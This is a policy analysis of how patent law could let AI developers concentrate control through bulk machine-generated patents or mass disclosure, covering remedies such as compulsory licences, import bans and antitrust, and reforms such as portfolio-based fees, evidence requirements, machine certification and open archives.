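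Since the *eBay* ruling, American judges no longer almost automatically order infringers to stop. Christopher Seaman's study of decisions up to the end of 2013 found that judges did so in 84% of cases when the patent owner competed with the infringer, but in only 21% when it didn't. An AI developer that licenses additives and makes no batteries usually wouldn't compete with the infringer. It could still earn royalties, but it would have trouble keeping a battery maker out of the market.

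The US government can use any patented invention without permission, and the owner can sue only for compensation. The same rule protects contractors that use the invention for the government with its consent. In 2001, after anthrax attacks by mail, the government considered buying copies of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut the price by almost half. The army could use this power to get cheap batteries, but it wouldn't help a company that sells electric cars to the public.

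Other governments can go further by issuing compulsory licences, which world trade rules allow. These let a company use a patent without the owner's agreement in return for payment. In 2012 India let the manufacturer Natco copy Bayer's cancer drug Nexavar for a 6% royalty, and the price fell by about 97%. The United States has no general law of this kind, but it has excluded patents from a dangerous field before. Since 1946, it has barred patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons.

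Antitrust law offers limited protection against a company that invents everything itself. The Supreme Court said in 1950 that accumulating patents, "no matter how many," isn't illegal in itself. Authorities can block a company from buying its rivals' patents, and they can act if it uses its own patents to support other illegal conduct. But a developer that honestly obtained patents on 10,000 additives found by its AI system could normally keep them all and refuse to license them.

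### If the government takes the owner's side

All of these powers are optional. A government that saw an AI developer as a national champion could leave them unused and enforce the company's patents more strictly than the law requires.

The United States already has most of the legal tools for concentrating power through patents. The International Trade Commission, a federal agency, can ban imports that infringe a patent without applying the *eBay* test that courts use to decide whether to grant an injunction. The patent owner must have a US industry to protect, but a large investment in licensing can be enough, so an AI developer without factories might qualify.

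The president can cancel such an import ban within 60 days. In 2013, the Obama administration canceled a ban Samsung had won on some older iPhones and iPads. In 2023, the Biden administration let a ban on certain Apple Watches stand. A government that wanted to favor one company could use this discretion to protect that company's patent portfolio from foreign competition.

American policy has recently shifted in favor of patent owners. In 2025, the USPTO made it much harder to challenge granted patents. That June, the agency and the Justice Department told a Texas court that a patent owner may suffer harm that money can't repair even if it makes no products. Both steps would help a company with a large portfolio of machine-written patents, though neither was about AI.

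A powerful government can also spread its patent rules abroad. From the early 1970s until 2005, India granted no patents on medicines themselves. It then had to start granting them because of a trade agreement that the United States and its drug companies had pushed for. A country with the leading AI developers could similarly require other countries to enforce those developers' patents in exchange for access to its models or its market.

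A rival power would be much harder to persuade. If the United States used 10,000 battery patents to keep Chinese products out, China could refuse to enforce American patents or issue compulsory licences for them. It could also encourage its own companies to patent the next generation of additives and keep American batteries out of China. The two countries would probably end up with separate protected markets, each with its own dominant companies. Consumers and small manufacturers in both countries would pay more.

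The company would also lose some independence. It could shut out rivals only as long as officials kept approving import bans and declining to use their other powers. In return, the government could ask for cheap licences for its contractors, or a say in who else gets a licence. It could also order the company to keep an invention secret for national security, which US law has allowed in peacetime since 1951. A few officials and executives would then decide together who could use the technology.

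## Which changes in the rules would shift the balance?

Most proposed changes would make patents more expensive to collect in bulk or less useful to their owners, and only a few would also limit mass disclosure. By late 2026, hardly any government appeared to have adopted such a change with AI in mind. China has gone furthest, with a rule against patent applications whose contents a computer generated at random.

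### Making bulk filing harder

Villasenor would limit how many provisional applications a single full application can rely on. This would make it harder to assemble an invention afterwards from many machine-written filings. The limit shouldn't stop an ordinary inventor who files provisional applications in January, March and June as the work progresses, then files a full application in December, so he suggests that the USPTO first study how many provisional applications people normally combine.

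The cap would barely affect the owner of the 10,000 electrolyte additives. Each additive has its own pages in one provisional application, so a patent on it needs only that one filing.

Villasenor also suggests removing the incentive to split long filings. The USPTO could cut its charge for every 50 extra pages from $450 to $150 once a filing passed 1,000 pages. Describing all the additives in one document would then cost about $155,000, slightly less than the $162,500 for 500 short ones. He accepts that this would help the people most likely to abuse the system, but thinks the agency could study a few long filings more easily than many short ones. The benefit looks small, because the agency already knows how many provisional applications each applicant files. There is no sign that it has taken up either idea.

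Fees that rise with the number of patents an owner holds, an option in *AI-Generated Inventions*, could have a much larger effect. Suppose the USPTO added 1% to a patent's fees for every ten patents the owner already held. An owner of 50 patents would pay 2% more in total. Patenting all 10,000 additives and keeping the patents for their full term would cost about $1.06 billion instead of $178 million.

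The company could avoid most of the higher fees by dividing the patents among 100 subsidiaries, which would bring the total back down to $186 million. The USPTO could respond by counting related companies as one owner, as it already does when deciding who qualifies for small-company discounts. But electronics companies whose engineers produced large portfolios without AI would also pay the higher fees, and they would lobby against the change.

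Congress has instead considered limiting how many patents an owner can use in court. In July 2024 the Senate passed a bill that would generally have limited the maker of a biological medicine to enforcing 20 patents of certain kinds against a company selling a copy. The House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended, and senators reintroduced it in 2025. A similar limit for batteries would make the last few thousand additive patents much less threatening.

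Another proposal would make applicants search the prior art themselves. US applicants must already tell the patent office about any important information they know of, which they list on a form called an IDS, but they don't have to look for it. Akopyan (2026), in *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS*, explains that a conversation with an AI system can trigger this duty if it reveals such information, but using AI alone doesn't. *AI-Generated Inventions* argues that a search would be little extra work for the owner of an inventing machine, because the machine has presumably gone through the prior art already.

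Applicants have little reason to look hard for a document that would prevent them from getting the patent. They could also bury it among hundreds of others, and examiners already ignore much of what applicants send them. An examiner with a good search tool could check for obvious omissions, but would then be doing the search anyway. In October 2025 the USPTO began a trial in which its own AI searches the prior art and sends applicants a short list of documents before examination starts.

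The rules could also require applicants to say whether they used AI to invent. Governments could then count machine-made inventions, which they can't do now. The Japan Patent Office's *AI発明の保護に関する調査研究報告書* (2026), a study of how the law should protect AI inventions, found no such requirement in Japan, the United States, Europe, Germany, China or South Korea. Most of the eleven companies and research institutes it covered saw no need for one yet. Some doubted that applicants would answer honestly, or that a company's patent department could get accurate answers from its inventors.

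China's rule acts more directly. According to the law firm Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner, it treats applications as abnormal if a computer generated their inventive content mainly at random, or if they simply combine different features. The country flagged almost a million abnormal applications in 2022, before this version took effect. The patent office, CNIPA (2023), lists penalties that include the loss of fee reductions, public naming and repayment of subsidies. These penalties should deter applicants who file junk to collect subsidies, but a rich company that wants the patents has less to fear. It could also argue that a model picking promising additives isn't generating them at random.

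Villasenor's harshest idea would apply after a patent reached court. In 2011 the Federal Circuit said that serious misconduct in getting one patent can make related patents unenforceable too. He asks whether the rule should cover every application the same inventor filed at about the same time. If it did, and one chemist had falsely claimed to have invented 500 additives, a rival could defeat all 500 patents in a single lawsuit. This would remove much of the advantage of a huge portfolio, which is that nobody can afford to challenge all of it. The company could limit the damage by making its chemists read everything and naming each of them on only a few patents.

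### Asking for better evidence

Rai would make applicants show that a scientist in the field would find their invention reliable. They could offer test results, a sound explanation, a description of a trustworthy method of discovery, or some combination. An applicant with a battery additive, for example, might report a short test in a small cell, or show that its model had correctly predicted the results of earlier tests. It wouldn't have to prove that the additive was ready to sell.

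Rai would protect applicants from some of the legal risk of describing their use of AI, to make them more willing to do so. If the description showed enough human involvement, the examiner would record that the application named the right inventors, and courts would treat that record as a defence against later challenges. She would also protect applicants against unfair use of the description to argue that the invention was obvious. A two-page description might be enough, about the length of the account in Insilico's journal article.

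A common objection is that start-ups need early patents to raise money for the tests Rai wants to see. She replies that describing a good method can be much cheaper than testing a drug in animals. The US Food and Drug Administration is developing public AI models that small companies could use to predict whether a molecule is toxic. In one study, a model trained by the drug company AbbVie correctly predicted more than 70% of the known unintended effects of 857 molecules.

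Examiners would have more to check, though, and they already have little time. They also can't easily tell whether a company has described its chemists' role truthfully, so a company that exaggerated that role could benefit from the protection. The stricter test would favor companies with good laboratories and well-tested models, which may include the largest AI developers. It would do most to stop companies from applying for patents on molecules nobody has examined.

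Rai would raise the standard for prior art too. A publication would count only if it gave a specific and scientifically plausible use for what it described. A bare list of 10,000 battery additives would not block a patent, but a list that explained how each one protects the electrode probably would. This test is easier to apply than Yordy's proposal that somebody must first have recognized the invention, because the examiner only has to read the document.

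Japan already comes closer to this than the United States. According to the Japan Patent Office study, Japanese examiners can use a publication only if a skilled person clearly could have carried out the invention it describes. Japanese courts also require that a reader can extract a definite technical idea from the document. Most of the companies interviewed thought the existing rules could deal with machine-written text, though some in chemicals and pharmaceuticals said that merely recording a compound in a database shouldn't make it prior art. JIPA, an association of Japanese companies, has told WIPO's patent law committee that publicly available technical information can count as prior art.

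In the United States, the courts or Congress would have to adopt Rai's proposals, although the patent office could start by issuing guidance. The office has since withdrawn the 2024 inventorship guidance that Rai had hoped to build on. The Agilent decision leaves the looser American standard for prior art in place.

The law firm Sterne Kessler would instead let owners file without naming a human inventor. It would replace "individual" with "inventive entity" in the statute and drop the inventor's oath.

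The companies in the Japanese study split four to four on whether the law should protect inventions that AI makes by itself. Drug companies wanted patents so they could recover the cost of trials. Some electronics and communications companies feared that rich foreign AI developers would collect enormous numbers of patents. Japan's patent policy panel plans to discuss AI again, according to MLex's *Japan patent panel to revisit AI, cross-border invention rules*.

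### Faster patents that give less control

*AI-Generated Inventions* proposes that patent offices examine an inventing machine instead of each invention. If the machine reliably produced new and non-obvious inventions, the office would certify it and grant patents on its output almost automatically. Examiners would check random samples and reexamine the machine after major changes. In return, the patents might expire sooner, or the owner might have to license them to everyone on fair terms. Owners could still choose ordinary examination for any invention.

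Governments have had trouble treating one kind of invention differently from others. When the USPTO began giving business-method applications an extra review in 2000, applicants reworded theirs to avoid it. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman think a voluntary certificate would avoid this problem, because owners would choose it only when they valued speed more than a stronger patent.

That choice would also limit what the certificate could achieve. Suppose an ordinary patent takes three years to obtain and expires twenty years after filing, while a certified one takes one year and expires after ten. The additive earned $10 million in its first year. If its earnings fell by half every year, the certified patent would protect about $10 million of them and the ordinary one only $2.5 million. If they fell by 10% a year, the certified patent would protect $55 million and the ordinary one $61 million.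 The owner would therefore keep ordinary patents on the inventions that stay valuable longest, and those also give it lasting control.

Certification could also let through many bad patents. If examiners checked 100 of a machine's 10,000 inventions and found five that failed, about 500 bad patents would probably remain. The three scholars themselves warn that the scheme could make large portfolios and patent thickets a bigger problem. No patent office is known to have tried it.

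International law makes it difficult for governments to weaken patents. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, requires members to let patents last at least twenty years from filing. It also generally requires them to consider compulsory licences one at a time, so a government couldn't simply order the owners of all machine-made inventions to license them.

Owners can, however, give up part of their rights voluntarily. American applicants often agree to an earlier expiry date to get a patent on a close variant of something they have already patented. Germany and the United Kingdom halve the renewal fees of owners who offer a licence to anyone who wants one. Higher renewal fees can also shorten the life of patents in practice, because owners stop paying for those that aren't worth the fee.

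A government could instead create a new right that isn't a patent, as the European Union did for databases. This might avoid the twenty-year minimum, but other countries wouldn't have to recognize the new right, and companies could still seek ordinary patents there.

### Paying for tests instead of ideas

*AI-Generated Inventions* suggests that governments auction the sole right to develop a known compound, much as they auction rights to radio frequencies. Officials could instead compare companies' development plans, but the paper predicts that this would be hard.

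An auction wouldn't stop a rich AI developer from buying the best rights, and a drug company might bid for a compound only to keep it from competing with its own medicine. The government could take back the right if the winner didn't start trials by a deadline. Money a company spends at the auction can't pay for trials, unless the government returns it to companies that complete them. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman say they haven't analysed the idea carefully, and it doesn't appear to have reached any legislature.

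Protection tied to safety testing already exists. Besides the American periods of about five and twelve years, European law has long given new medicines about ten years before copies can go on sale. US law similarly protects companies that submit safety data on pesticides. Rai expects such schemes to become more important if AI can reliably invent things that are too obvious to patent but still need expensive testing.

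A company has to test a molecule to get this protection, so listing it isn't enough. The company can get the protection even if somebody else published the molecule years earlier, so mass disclosure would no longer leave the company that ran the trials without a reward. But longer protection would keep medicines expensive for longer, including some that companies would have developed anyway. It wouldn't help with batteries, because manufacturers don't need a regulator's approval to profit from an additive. A company with an older patent on the molecule could also still block the drug, unless the new protection replaced patents altogether.

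### Keeping a field open

Publishers can make disclosure more effective without any change in the law. A public archive of electrolyte additives could give each one a searchable entry with a synthesis, a use and test results. Testing the 500 most promising additives at $5,000 each would cost $2.5 million, which a group of battery makers could easily share.

In 1999, ten large drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, did something similar for common variations in human DNA. They released more than a million variations and filed patent applications to secure early dates, without intending to keep any patents. India's government runs an archive of traditional medicine that patent examiners abroad can search. The government says the archive has caused more than 200 patent applications to be refused, withdrawn or narrowed. People had checked the material in both archives,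 so these examples don't show that an enormous machine-written list would work as well.

An archive can't remove patents that companies already hold, but the owners can agree not to enforce them against one another. IBM, Sony and others set up the Open Invention Network in 2005 to protect the Linux operating system. Members let one another use their patents for Linux and a list of related programs without charge, and they can also use the network's own patents. Thousands of companies have joined, including Microsoft. Battery makers could draw up a similar list of additives and share their patents on them.

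The Open Invention Network works partly because its members use Linux and would lose from a patent war over it. An AI developer that licenses patents on battery additives but makes no batteries has much less reason to join a similar network for batteries. LOT Network deals with part of this problem by automatically giving members a licence if another member's patent passes to a company that mainly makes money by suing. A promise by one company about its own patents, such as OpenAI's, may not bind a later buyer.

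Making patents free doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them. From 2008 to 2016, IBM, Nokia and other companies offered free use of patents on environmental technology through the Eco-Patent Commons. Jorge Contreras, Bronwyn Hall and Christian Helmers studied the project and found no clear sign that it had spread the inventions.

Some countries also let a company continue using an invention if it started before somebody else applied for the patent. Most companies in the Japan Patent Office study wanted this right to cover inventions that AI made by itself. A battery maker that kept an additive secret could then continue to use it after an AI developer patented it. The battery maker would need records showing when its own AI had found the additive, and the patent's owner would find it harder to predict who might be allowed to keep using it. Experts in the study disagreed about whether the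 wording of Japan's current law already covers inventions made by AI alone.

In US law, a company accused of infringing a patent can generally use its earlier use of the invention as a defense only if that use was commercial and began at least a year before the other side filed. This would rarely help a developer that leads its rivals by three months. Congress could shorten the period, but no such change appears to be under way.

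### Which changes limit publishers too?

| Change | Effect on automated patenting | Effect on mass disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on provisional applications | Slightly weaker | None |
| Fees that rise with portfolio size | Weaker | Probably more of it |
| Applicants' own searches | Slightly weaker | Stronger, because old publications become easier to find |
| Excluding huge databases from prior art | Stronger | Weaker |
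| More evidence for both patents and prior art | Weaker | Weaker |
| Certified inventing machines | More patents, with less power each | None |
| Auctioned rights that replace patents | Weaker | Weaker |
| Protection for safety testing, alongside patents | Little changed | Does less harm to drug development |
| Tested public archives | Weaker | Stronger |
| Patent pools and rights for earlier users | Weaker | None |

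Only two of these changes clearly weaken both mechanisms. Auctions would weaken them by replacing patents in some fields, but this would take new laws and probably years of negotiation. Rai's evidence requirement could work within the existing patent system, but AI makes the requirement easier to meet. A company whose model makes accurate predictions, and whose robots can test them cheaply, could still patent or publish thousands of additives.
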